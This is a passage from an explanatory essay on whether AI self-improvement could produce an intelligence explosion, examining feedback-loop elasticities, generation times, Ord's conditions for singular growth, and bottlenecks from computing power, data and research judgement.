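In the median case, self-improvement produces something closer to a constant speed-up than a growing one. At the recent pace, software doubles every three months, with each doubling worth as much as doubling the number of AI researchers. When the simulation starts, progress becomes eight times faster, and the doubling time drops to about eleven days. After eight more doublings it is just under ten days, and then it begins to lengthen, passing a month by the end of the year. Software doubles about 26 times in that year instead of four. Nearly all of this increase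 comes from the initial eightfold jump, and the feedback keeps that jump from fading only for about the first five months. The more dramatic outcomes require higher returns and a more distant ceiling.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong objected that half the inputs to one of the main estimates in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* were guesses by five employees of AI companies. The commenter worried that people would mistake the formal presentation for evidence. Davidson and Houlden call the model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and warn that its results can be no better than its inputs. The model is more useful for showing which guesses matter most to the results than for the percentages it produces.

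### Is the loop strong enough yet?

Those forecasts begin with full automation. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is already strong enough in 2026, while people still do much of the research. In this loop, better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to the research effort, and more research effort finds better algorithms. Each link has an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. Multiplying the three elasticities gives the strength of the loop.

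If the product is 0.5, a 1% gain in efficiency leads to another 0.5%, then 0.25%, and the effect dies out. If it is above 1, each round adds more than the last, and progress accelerates even with a constant number of people and computers. Full automation in Jones's model is a special case where 1% more efficiency means 1% more research labour, so the product equals the return to research.

To quantify the links, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results on many tests into one score. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7. Data on past models suggest that 1% more efficiency adds about 0.065 points, so each extra point takes about 15% more efficiency. (The researchers define capability so that 0.01 points count as a 1% gain, which makes the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency 6.5.) For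 the loop to sustain itself, each extra point has to raise research effort enough to produce another 15% gain in efficiency. With a return to research of 1, that takes 15% more research effort.

They estimate the actual increase at 9% per point. The estimate starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and by 2026 Anthropic's engineers said AI made them about four times as productive. A 9% gain per point, compounded over 16 points, is roughly a fourfold gain. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, the engineers would have had to become about ten times as productive.

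Multiplying 1, 0.09 and 6.5 gives about 0.6, which is still below the 1 needed for the loop to sustain an acceleration by itself. But a 1% gain would still lead to another 0.6%, then 0.36% and so on, for a total of about 2.5%. In the long run, a company that keeps adding people and chips would progress about 2.5 times as fast as it would without the loop. If the product were 0.9, it would progress ten times as fast. Progress could therefore become extremely fast before the product reached 1, but it would slow down again once the company stopped adding people and chips.

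### How much to trust the 0.6

The estimated return to research of 1 is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, with both tripling each year. AI companies don't publish how they divide their research budgets, so the growth of effort is a guess based on staff numbers and chips. That guess may be too low, which would put the return below 1. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

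The figure for efficiency growth could be wrong in the other direction. The tripling comes from a 2024 study of the main phase of training. Anson Ho, of Epoch AI, estimated in February 2026 that efficiency improves tenfold a year when everything else developers do to a model is included. That figure would raise the return to about 2.1 and the product to about 1.2, which is above the threshold and would reverse the conclusion.

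The 6.5 figure relies on the assumption that better algorithms raise capability as much as more computing power does. Cunningham and colleagues cite contrary evidence that algorithms for the main phase of training have improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Some improvements may therefore be of little use without bigger computers, which would weaken a self-improvement loop running on fixed hardware. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit big computers because their computers kept getting bigger, and an AI limited to fixed hardware might look for a different kind.

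The 9% is the least reliable number. It depends on the engineers' fourfold estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high and which comes from users of a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. If the true figure were twofold, each point would add only about 4% and the product would be about 0.3. Even an accurate figure for engineers would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power that AI doesn't make more productive. On the other hand, 9% is an average over more than a year. Cunningham and colleagues note that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, so the latest point may well add more than the average.

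Together, these doubts allow for a product anywhere from about 0.3 to somewhat above 1. There is better evidence that the loop is getting stronger than there is for any particular value, since AI gave engineers little measurable help in early 2025 and plainly gives them some now. Cunningham and colleagues say the ideal evidence for the missing elasticity would be a randomised trial of how much an extra unit of capability helps researchers.

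Their calibration also leaves out the feedback through money, in which better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which make AI better still. When they include this, the condition depends on the sum of the loops' strengths, so a software loop at 0.6 would need another 0.4 from revenue and investment to reach the threshold. They expect the financial loops to be slower than the software loop, and including them means estimating five more elasticities.

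### Why the loop may not stay above 1

Even a product above 1 would describe only the present, because the elasticities change as AI improves. AI will probably improve some parts of its own training much faster than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, so efficiency nearly doubles. Further work on that process then achieves little, and progress stalls unless AI can also improve the other one. Some parts also have little room to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then slows.

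Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reached a very similar threshold in a different way. His "reproduction number" is the strength of the feedback divided by the rate at which research gets harder. It works like the reproduction number of a disease, which is the number of people each patient infects. If it is above 1, small improvements grow from one generation of AI to the next. In his model, the number eventually falls below 1 again as researchers near the limits of their current approach. A new approach could push those limits back and start another period of growth.

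In this model, extra staff and computing power speed up progress without changing the reproduction number, because they make AI better and use up the easier ideas at the same rate. Slow progress doesn't rule out amplification, since a reproduction number just above 1 produces an acceleration too gentle to notice at first.

Burtsev also shows that several companies can pass the threshold together when none would alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.6 from its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from the other's, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. Together they have a reproduction number of 1.1. Cunningham and colleagues take their productivity figure from one company and most of their growth rates from the whole industry, so it isn't clear how much of this exchange the 0.6 already includes.

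## How long each round of improvement takes

Suppose every new AI system is 50% better than the one that helped make it. If each round of improvement takes three months, a company completes four rounds in a year and ends up with AI about 5 times as good (1.5⁴). If each round takes one month, it completes twelve and ends up with AI about 130 times as good (1.5¹²). To match that with three-month rounds, it would have to make every system about 3.4 times as good as the last.

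The *generation time* is the time between an AI system and the better system it helps to make. Equations such as dA/dt = kA^r leave it out because they treat improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately contributing to the next. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that the generation time largely determines how explosive the growth can be.

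The example overstates the benefit of short rounds, though, because researchers with one month instead of three have less time to find improvements. If a third of the time yields a third of the gain, each monthly system is about 17% better than the last, and AI ends the year 6.4 times as good. The small advantage over quarterly rounds comes only from compounding more often, as with interest paid monthly instead of quarterly. For AI to become nearly 130 times as good, the research within each round must also get faster, so it matters what takes up the time.

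### Neurons and processors

The phrase "computational timescale" suggests that AI research could run at the speed of a processor. Neurons in the cortex typically fire a few times a second, according to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, while an AI chip goes through more than a billion cycles a second. By this measure, the chip is several hundred million times faster than the brain.

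That ratio is nearly useless, because the brain does so many things in parallel. It has about 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each carries a few signals a second, for a total of several hundred trillion. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates of the brain's capacity of 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ operations a second, roughly the same range as a large AI chip. The chip takes each step far faster than the brain does, but a language model needs an enormous number of steps to produce one word.

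Comparing output is more informative. The paper on memory discusses an estimate by the biologists Zheng and Meister that people act on about 10 bits of information a second, whether they are typing, talking or solving a Rubik's cube, although their eyes take in about a billion. English text carries roughly one bit per letter, so 10 bits a second is about two words a second, the pace of a very fast typist. A model that writes sixty words a second is therefore thirty times as fast, which happens to be the advantage that Davidson and Houlden assumed for their AI researchers. The advantage still depends on the problem. If the model has to write 100,000 words of reasoning first, it will take almost half an hour to solve something that a person might settle in ten minutes.

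Copying probably matters more than speed. Anyone with a trained model's files can start another copy in minutes, and Hutter notes that the only costs are developing the original and the memory and computing power the copies use. A thousand copies can try a thousand ideas at once, but unlike one copy working a thousand times as fast, they can't finish a ten-step argument in a tenth of the time if each step depends on the one before. Hutter also saw no clear sign that decisions become more intelligent as more individuals take part.

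Faster thinking does not speed up the rest of the world. Hutter imagines speeding up a thinker and leaving its surroundings alone. The thinker has more time to consider each observation but gets less new information per hour of thought, and there may be a limit to how much anyone can do with that information. Suppose an AI researcher spends one day planning an experiment and six days waiting for a model to train. Thinking thirty times as fast cuts the planning to 48 minutes but shortens the week by only 14%. The pace of most AI research therefore depends mainly on how long training runs and experiments take.

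### From seconds to decades

People and AI systems can improve AI in many ways, and the slowest rounds take several hundred million times as long as the fastest. According to Ord, a round takes seconds for the software around a model, months for pretraining and decades for a new kind of lithography. The other times in this section are rough industry norms.

| What AI improves | What one round involves | Time for one round |
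| --- | --- | --- |
| Software around a model | Rewriting its instructions, tools and memory | Seconds to days |
| Post-training | Training a finished model further, largely by trial and error | Weeks to months |
| Pretraining | Training a new model to predict a huge body of text | Several months |
| Chip design | Designing a better chip for existing factories | One to three years |
| Chip factories | Building and equipping a new plant | Two to five years |
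| Lithography | Inventing a new way to print circuits on chips | Decades |

*Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and Will MacAskill, sorts such loops into three kinds. Software feedback, shown in the top half of the table, covers everything that makes AI better on the chips a company already has. In chip-technology feedback, AI helps design better chips and the machines that make them. In chip-production feedback, AI helps build more chips, which also requires construction, machinery and eventually robots. Hutter similarly distinguished "inward" from "outward" explosions. In an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter is turned into ever better computers until they are as good as physics allows. In an outward explosion, more and more matter is turned into computers until there is none left within reach.

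The fast loops may produce only limited gains. Ord considers an AI agent that keeps redesigning the software around its model while the model itself stays the same. If each redesign brings only half the gain of the one before, the agent will soon stop getting noticeably better, even if it does a redesign every minute. It would then need a new model to improve much further.

Developers disagree about how far post-training can go before the same thing happens. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence that pretraining produces. If this view is right, AI can't improve for long without new rounds of pretraining. But Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores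 of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a part of post-training. So the faster loop can add a lot without any improvement in the slower one, though we can't tell from one pair of models how many times developers could repeat this.

### Can training runs get shorter?

Epoch AI found that the time companies spend training their largest language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 each year since 2020. If the rest of each round of improvement stays the same length, rounds are getting longer, but an intelligence explosion requires them to get shorter.

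There is a limit to this growth, because a model that takes too long to train is out of date when it is finished. A run of T years gets T years' worth of computing, but it uses the chips and methods of T years ago. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, the effective size of a run that ends on a given date is proportional to

T·e^(−gT)

This is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI estimates that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.35 times as much chip performance. Together these give a factor of about 4 a year, so g is 1.4 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI expected companies to reach this limit around May 2027, give or take a couple of years.

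The formula also implies that training runs will get shorter if progress speeds up. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would be about a month, since a longer run would miss too many improvements. Companies have been using their efficiency gains to train bigger models, but they could use them to train models faster instead.

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how much retraining would slow the acceleration. In its median estimate, before accounting for retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times for software progress to become twice as fast once AI does all the research. But for the whole cycle to take half as long, training has to take half as long too. This requires one more doubling, used to train an equally good model in half the time instead of a better one.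 With six doublings needed instead of five, the acceleration is about 20% slower. Retraining matters most in the most explosive cases, such as an aggressive scenario where it raises the number of doublings needed from one to two.

This calculation assumes that companies shorten their training runs gradually as progress speeds up. If AI took over the research suddenly, training runs might still take a hundred days, and the delay would be much longer. In one of Forethought's simulations, software becomes infinitely good after 5 months without retraining and 16 months with it, or 10 months if the runs had already come down to 30 days. All of these results also assume that developers can spread training over enough chips at once. If they can't, the delay could be much longer.

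Some signs suggest that the gaps between training runs have been shrinking. In early 2025, Forethought put a leading training run at about three months and the time between leading models at one to two years. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post from late 2026, estimated from public information that OpenAI had gone from one pretraining generation to the next in five or six months. The largest runs still took three or four months. This is an outsider's guess, and a model's release date isn't the date its training run ended. If the estimate is about right, companies have eliminated most of the time between runs, and any further large reduction would have to come from shortening the runs themselves. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning, which would settle such questions.

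### Infinitely many rounds

Ord's main result concerns singular growth, in which AI would become infinitely capable by some date. This can't happen if rounds of improvement can't get shorter than some minimum. Suppose A, the measure of how good the AI is, starts at 1 and each round adds A² to it. A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806, and is above three million after the fifth round. But if each round takes a month, only twelve rounds fit into a year, and a finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity.

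If one unit of time is a month, A reaches infinity after exactly one month under the continuous equation dA/dt = A², but only reaches 2 in the example with rounds. This is because infinitely many tiny improvements build on each other within that month in the continuous version, while nobody benefits from an improvement until the round ends in the version with rounds.

To reach infinity by a given date, a process made of rounds has to fit infinitely many of them in before that date. The rounds therefore have to shorten quickly enough for their lengths to have a finite sum. Rounds of 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, each half as long as the last, add up to 24 months. Rounds of 12, 6, 4, 3 months and so on, which are a year divided by 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, have no finite sum, even though they eventually become shorter than a second. Ord calls this requirement the Zeno condition, after the Greek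 philosopher who puzzled over how a runner can cover infinitely many ever shorter distances.

The gains must also add up to infinity, or else ability would stay finite even after infinitely many rounds. This "boundlessness condition" is fairly easy to meet. Gains can shrink every round and still meet it, as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on do, but if they start at 1 and halve every round, they never total more than 2.

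Ord proves that singular growth happens if and only if both conditions hold. Greatly exceeding one doesn't make up for narrowly failing the other. If round n takes 1/n months, A never becomes infinite, even if every round multiplies it by 2^A. But if round n takes 1/n^1.01 months and adds only 1/n to A, A becomes infinite after a little over eight years.

Real rounds overlap, since researchers keep working while a model trains, but Ord gets the same result from a continuous equation in which progress today depends on how good AI was one generation time ago. If that delay can't fall below some minimum length, growth can speed up forever but can't reach infinity in a finite time. Shrinking doubling times aren't evidence that it will, because they can occur even when rounds don't get shorter. In the example where A grows by A² each month, the doubling time falls towards zero while every round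 still takes a month.

### Solomonoff's four years

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, described a loop in 1985 that meets both conditions. Computers had been doubling in speed about every two years. If AI systems took over designing them, each doubling would also double the speed of the designers, as with Yudkowsky's engineers who run on their own chips. The doublings would take 2, 1, ½, ¼ years and so on, so infinitely many would be complete in four years. Hutter remarks that Moore's law would then in a sense imply its own breakdown, through an enormous speedup rather than the slowdown people usually expect.

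The roboticist Hans Moravec later noticed that the speeds don't have to keep doubling for the total time to be finite. It's enough if the second generation of machines is 4 times as fast as the first, the third 9 times, the fourth 16 times, and so on. If they are only 2, 3, 4 and so on times as fast, the total time is infinite.

In Solomonoff's series, the fifth doubling would already have to take six weeks and the eleventh seventeen hours, but a wafer of advanced chips spends about three months in the factory. Designing chips faster doesn't speed up the chemical baths and deposition steps, and designs that needed a new process would also require new factories. If rounds could never take less than three months, chips would double in speed at most four times a year, becoming up to 16 times as fast each year. That would be much faster than in the past, but it would still be ordinary exponential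 growth.

Each kind of feedback seems unlikely to meet all of Ord's conditions. Rewriting the software around a model takes almost no time, but the gains probably run out. Better chips and factories leave much more room for improvement, but their rounds are the hardest to shorten. Pretraining is somewhere in between. Nobody knows the minimum generation time for any of these loops, so this isn't a proof. But singular growth would require no minimum at all, which Ord reasonably thinks is very unlikely.

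### Speeding up, then levelling off

If each round of improvement has a minimum length, Ord expects growth to go through four phases. At first, people do the research and AI improves exponentially at a human pace. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is super-exponential. When rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, but at a machine pace. Finally, AI approaches some ceiling and levels off.

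If each round made AI 50% better, a human pace of one round a year would make it 1.5 times as good each year. If rounds shortened to one month and stayed that length, AI would become about 130 times as good each year. If AI had room to improve a millionfold, it would reach that limit in less than three years at this pace. The fast phase could therefore be short even without singular growth, and the exact growth equation might not matter much to people living through it.

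The phases depend on each round improving AI by about the same percentage. If each round added a fixed amount instead, growth during the fast phase would eventually become linear. If the gains shrank quickly enough, AI might level off before generation times reached their minimum.

Ord also warns that an explosion might end before it reaches the limits of intelligence itself. Silicon chips may have a much lower limit than physics does, and neural networks may have a lower limit than some other kind of AI. Training data may contain too little about skills that people rarely write down. An AI could therefore improve explosively and still end up far from all-knowing, and two explosions that started differently might stop at different levels.

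### Infinity on the wrong scale

A graph can rise towards infinity even when the underlying change is small. For example, engineers often measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures. An AI system that does one task a minute and gets 99% of them right fails about once every 100 minutes. At 99.9% it fails about once every 1,000 minutes, and at 100% the time between failures is infinite, although accuracy has risen by only one percentage point in total.

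Hutter made the same point with chess, where there is a perfect way to play. Suppose a perfect program scores 1 and the best available program improves steadily until it gets there. Measured by 1/(1−score) instead, the program goes from 10 at a score of 0.9 to 100 at 0.99, and to infinity at 1. Hutter thought the original scale more plausible, since a perfect player is not infinitely better than a nearly perfect one.

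Ord compares this to black holes. The physicist Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 equations had an infinity at the edge of a black hole, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from the choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre remained in any coordinates. For AI, switching to a scale with a maximum can remove an infinity, but taking the logarithm of a measure can't, because the logarithm goes to infinity too.

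This affects some popular measures of AI progress. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord points out that it resembles the time between failures. It could become infinite if a system became perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work METR tests, even if it was still poor at learning from experience or having original ideas. Algorithmic efficiency has a similar weakness, since unlimited computing power might not make AI good at tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically.

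The choice of measure can also make growth look suddenly faster. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly its models predict text they haven't seen, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than in the years before. But Kaplan (2026) notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this measure doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. It hardly changed between GPT-4o and o3, the pair in Lorica's comparison, although o3 was far more capable. Someone who tracked only the loss would have missed that improvement and might have thought progress began in 2026. The post by gw explains part of the jump more simply, as the result of OpenAI having trouble scaling up pretraining for two years and then getting two years of improvements into its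 models at once. A delayed round looks like acceleration when it finishes, but that doesn't mean the next round will be shorter.

### Ten years of progress in one

Ord thinks self-improving AI could be dangerous despite the obstacles to singular growth, even if it only sped up progress by a constant factor of ten. A company three months ahead of a rival would then have a lead equal to two and a half years at the old pace, which might be enough to make the race winner-take-all. Each new model would also be a much larger jump in ability, so society would have less chance to learn from the mistakes of moderately powerful ones.

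Speed itself isn't what makes this dangerous. Hutter imagines a simulated society running on a computer that somebody then makes faster. If the people and everything around them speed up equally, they don't notice, because their days feel as long as ever and their laws and friendships seem to change at the usual rate. They would see a difference only if they could look out at the real world, where everyone would seem slower but no less intelligent. If the computer sped up without limit in the right way, an endless future for them could fit into a finite time for us, and they would see the outside world come to a halt.

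A tenfold speed-up of AI research would not be uniform in this way. A safety team that still needed six months to study a new model would publish its findings after five years' worth of progress, and the people deciding how to respond would be reading about a model nobody used any more.

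## What can hold up AI research: computing power, data and judgement

In Davidson and Houlden's example, 900 times as much research labour makes software progress only 15 times as fast. AI researchers still need chips for their experiments, data to train models on, and some way of telling whether an idea was any good. If AI multiplies the labour while these other inputs stay scarce, progress depends on how well the extra labour can make up for the shortage.

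### A hundred times the researchers

A taxi firm with one car gains nothing from a second driver on the same shift. Economists call drivers and cars complements, because neither is much use without the other. Farm workers and weeding machines are substitutes, because a farmer with plenty of one can manage with little of the other. Most pairs of inputs lie in between, and the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If salaries rise by 1% relative to the price of computing power, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more computing power per researcher.

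The usual formula treats σ as constant. Let K be the computing power for experiments and L the research labour, both starting at 1. If they have equal weights, research output is

Y = (½K^ρ + ½L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/σ

Now suppose K stays at 1 while L rises to 100. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and Y = 2/(1 + 1/100), so output doesn't quite double. If σ is 2, then ρ is ½ and Y = (½ + 5)², so output rises about 30-fold. (At exactly 1, the formula becomes the square root of K × L.)

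| Elasticity of substitution | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

Any elasticity below 1 puts a ceiling on output that no amount of labour can raise, but the height of that ceiling varies greatly with the elasticity. At 0.9 it would be 512, and a company could speed up for a long time before noticing it.

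### Opposite answers from the same four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their 27 observations drew on figures for staff, salaries, chip rental prices and training runs. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gave an elasticity of about 2.6, which would mean that labour and computing power can easily replace each other.

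They then counted experiments instead of raw computing power. A test on a small model may not show what works in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the company's best models. As those models grow, each experiment takes more chips. Whitfill and Wu therefore divided the computing power for research by the computing power for training, and estimated an elasticity of −0.1. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

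The answers differ because the price of computing power fell while the price of a large experiment rose faster than salaries. Companies were spending a growing share of their research money on computing power. If it was getting cheaper, that suggests they were using it in place of people. But if the price that matters is that of a large experiment, they were spending a larger share on computing power even as the experiments they needed it for became more expensive, so they probably couldn't do without it.

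Neither number deserves much confidence. Whitfill and Wu had no data on research computing power, so they assumed it was a third of training computing power at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of large experiments constant by assumption, and it's hard to learn how companies cope with fewer experiments from data in which the number never changes. The estimate of 2.6 isn't robust either. It drops to 1.5 with data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate chip prices differently. They call that last result qualitatively similar, although it is on the other side of 1. (With equal weights, an elasticity of 0.89 would put the ceiling at around 300, so the practical difference might be small.)

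In Whitfill and Wu's model, if the elasticity is above 1, better software alone can cause an explosion when the return to research is also above 1, as in Jones's equation. If the elasticity is exactly 1, with equal weights, the return has to be above 2. If the elasticity is below 1, there can be an explosion only if ideas get easier to find as AI improves. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

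### Getting more out of each experiment

AI research involves a lot of trial and error. Once researchers have made their experiments as efficient as possible, adding researchers won't help much, and each new idea will take more experiments to find than the last. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this the best objection to an explosion driven by software alone. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of brilliant researchers would speed up progress only five or six times.

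AI systems that do research run on the same kind of chips as their experiments, so a company with a fixed stock has to choose between more researchers and more experiments. Better algorithms may also need bigger training runs to be of any use. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme model in which capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is computing power for training. Once A is larger than T, further improvements to the algorithms don't raise capability until the company gets more chips.

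Forethought replies that factories are a poor guide to AI research. The manufacturing estimates typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, but AI could change it by a factor of thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. Better researchers could test ideas on smaller models, stop unpromising experiments early and choose more carefully what to try. Doubling software efficiency also lets the same chips run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

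A sceptic can answer that companies use efficiency gains to build bigger models, so large experiments don't get cheaper. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips for a decade, so the number of large experiments the world could run fell, yet algorithms kept improving. This is a good argument, but it assumes that experiments were already scarce relative to people. If people were the scarcer input, having fewer experiments would have slowed progress only a little at the time, but could slow it a lot once AI labour is plentiful.

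Forethought guesses that σ lies between 0.83 and 1. With 100 times the labour, output would be 6 times as high at the bottom of that range and 10 times as high at the top. With 100,000 times the labour, it would be 20 and 316 times as high. Computing power would then matter much more late in an explosion than at the start. Forethought puts the chance of an explosion at 10–40%, defining one as at least a 100,000-fold increase in effective computing power for training within a year, without more hardware.

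The best evidence would come from experiments, as *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* argues. A company could give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest the cheaper method of asking managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. But doubling is probably too small a change to be informative. In the formula above, doubling only the labour raises output by 33% if σ is 0.5 and by 46% if σ is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the labour, output would be 1.8 or 4.3 times as high, a difference that should be much easier to notice.

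### What models learn from

Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that most apparent progress in algorithms comes from better data, including careful filtering of the text that models learn from and new material for post-training. Filtering probably gives a one-time gain, because a company can remove the junk from its data only once. Tasks for reinforcement learning are easier to produce in quantity, and AI can help design them. A 2024 study by Anson Ho and others suggests instead that most algorithmic progress lets models learn more from the same data. If so, better algorithms would ease a shortage of data.

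AI can make its own data when a computer can work out the results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself for three days, without any human games, and became far better than any person. This worked because the rules of Go determine who has won. A program can't learn how patients respond to a new drug this way, so AI may have unlimited practice in some fields and very little in others.

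In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) doubts that large collections of existing knowledge will make up the difference. He grants that training an AI on the entire Library of Congress would improve it, but observes that humanity already has this knowledge, which "has only taken us so far". He has a point, but no person has read more than a tiny fraction of the library, and an AI trained on all of it might notice connections between fields that nobody has studied together.

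A company could test how much it depends on data by training an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data. If most of the improvement came with the new data, and each further gain needed more expensive data than the last, data would be holding progress back. If the new algorithm did nearly as well on the old data as on the new, data wouldn't be the constraint. Outsiders can't currently tell which is the case, because there are hardly any estimates of what AI companies spend on data.

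### Results that are hard to check

If an AI system rewrites a program to make it faster, a computer can time the new version and compare its answers with the old ones, often within minutes. Testing whether a new model design works at full scale may take months of training. Some skills, such as setting the direction of a research field, have no agreed test. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect AI to help most with work that is easy to check, such as making finished models run on fewer chips, and less with designing new ones.

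Results are sometimes hard to check only because computing power is short. With enough chips, a company could try every promising design at full size. But more chips don't help when there is no test to run. The lack of a test also affects what AI learns, since reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt. Progress could speed up in software, games and mathematics while work without clear scores improves slowly.

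Skills from easily checked work might still carry over to other work. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a system that, while trying to raise its benchmark scores, discovers an algorithm that learns from very few examples and keeps learning while in use. This would help with almost every task, most of which no one had set out to improve.

Companies could test whether checking is the bottleneck by recording which parts of their models AI has improved. Checking probably is the bottleneck if AI keeps making existing designs cheaper to run but rarely produces a better one. It would also suggest a bottleneck if test scores rose while experts who didn't know which model had done the work saw no improvement in open-ended projects. Equally large gains in easy-to-check and hard-to-check work would be evidence that checking isn't much of an obstacle.

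### Deciding what to try

Researchers call the skill of choosing research goals and judging results "taste", and people still mostly supply it. Tests of AI's taste have given mixed results. If AI can do everything else, the time people spend on these judgements limits how fast research can go. Suppose a team spends a tenth of its time choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the team would become at most ten times as fast. To go faster still, it would have to employ more people with good judgement or leave some of the decisions to AI.

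Judgement also affects how much computing power a company needs. Good judgement is more valuable when chips are scarce, because a team that can't test all its ideas has to pick the most promising ones. AI systems with better judgement would therefore ease a chip shortage. It is hard to measure the shortage of chips separately from the shortage of judgement, because a company that seems to need more chips may instead need to stop running pointless experiments.

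The most direct way to test whether human judgement is still a scarce input would be to let AI choose the experiments in some randomly selected projects and have people choose them in the rest. Both groups would use the same chips, and the same AI systems would do all the other work. If the projects led by people made clearly more progress, human judgement would still be scarce. A growing backlog of finished experiments waiting for someone to interpret them would suggest the same thing.

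### Growth spurts

Removing one bottleneck often exposes another. Suppose a model's training depends on two processes whose costs add up. If their efficiencies are A₁ and A₂, overall efficiency A is given by

1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

If both processes start at 2, A is 1. If AI then raises only A₂ tenfold, A rises to 1.82, and another tenfold gain takes it only to 1.98. The gains shrink as A approaches a ceiling of 2, as in the example with an elasticity of 0.5.

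The gains fade because the improved process comes to use only a tiny share of the total resources. At first, raising A₂ by 1% raises A by 0.5%. After A₂ has grown tenfold, another 1% raises A by 0.09%, and after a second tenfold gain, by 0.01%. Any feedback loop that works by improving this process weakens in proportion. A loop with a strength of 1.5, well above the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, would fall to about 0.27 after the first tenfold gain.

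If AI then learned to make the other process ten times as efficient, A would jump from 1.98 to 18, which would be another of the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect.

A spurt can also end because a process is close to perfect. If a program uses half of a chip's capacity, halving the unused share brings it to 75% and makes the program 1.5 times as fast. Halving the unused share again adds only 17% to the speed, and a third halving adds 7%.

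During a spurt, progress can look just like the start of an intelligence explosion. Knowing how many components are improving helps to tell them apart. If nearly all of the gains come from one component, they will probably run out soon, but if AI is improving dozens, new spurts may begin before the old ones end and add up to steady growth. Cunningham and colleagues report that many people have seen AI agents make quick gains on an optimisation problem and then run into diminishing returns. We would expect this from agents working on a single component, and we can't infer from it how they would do if they could switch to another.

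### Chollet's argument from surroundings

François Chollet, who created the AI programming library Keras, thinks bottlenecks like these are universal. In AI Podcast Clips' interview *François Chollet*, he agreed that self-improvement is real but said that improving one part of a system makes another part the bottleneck. His main example is science, where he argued in *The Singularity is not coming* in 2012 that progress has been linear, although the number of scientists has grown exponentially and each generation can build on earlier results.

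His 2017 essay *The impossibility of intelligence explosion* added that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing, tools and a whole civilization as well as a brain, so a better brain in the same surroundings wouldn't accomplish much more. He noted that people with extremely high IQs don't take over the world. No individual has ever designed an intelligence greater than their own, and he expected the same to be true of AI systems.

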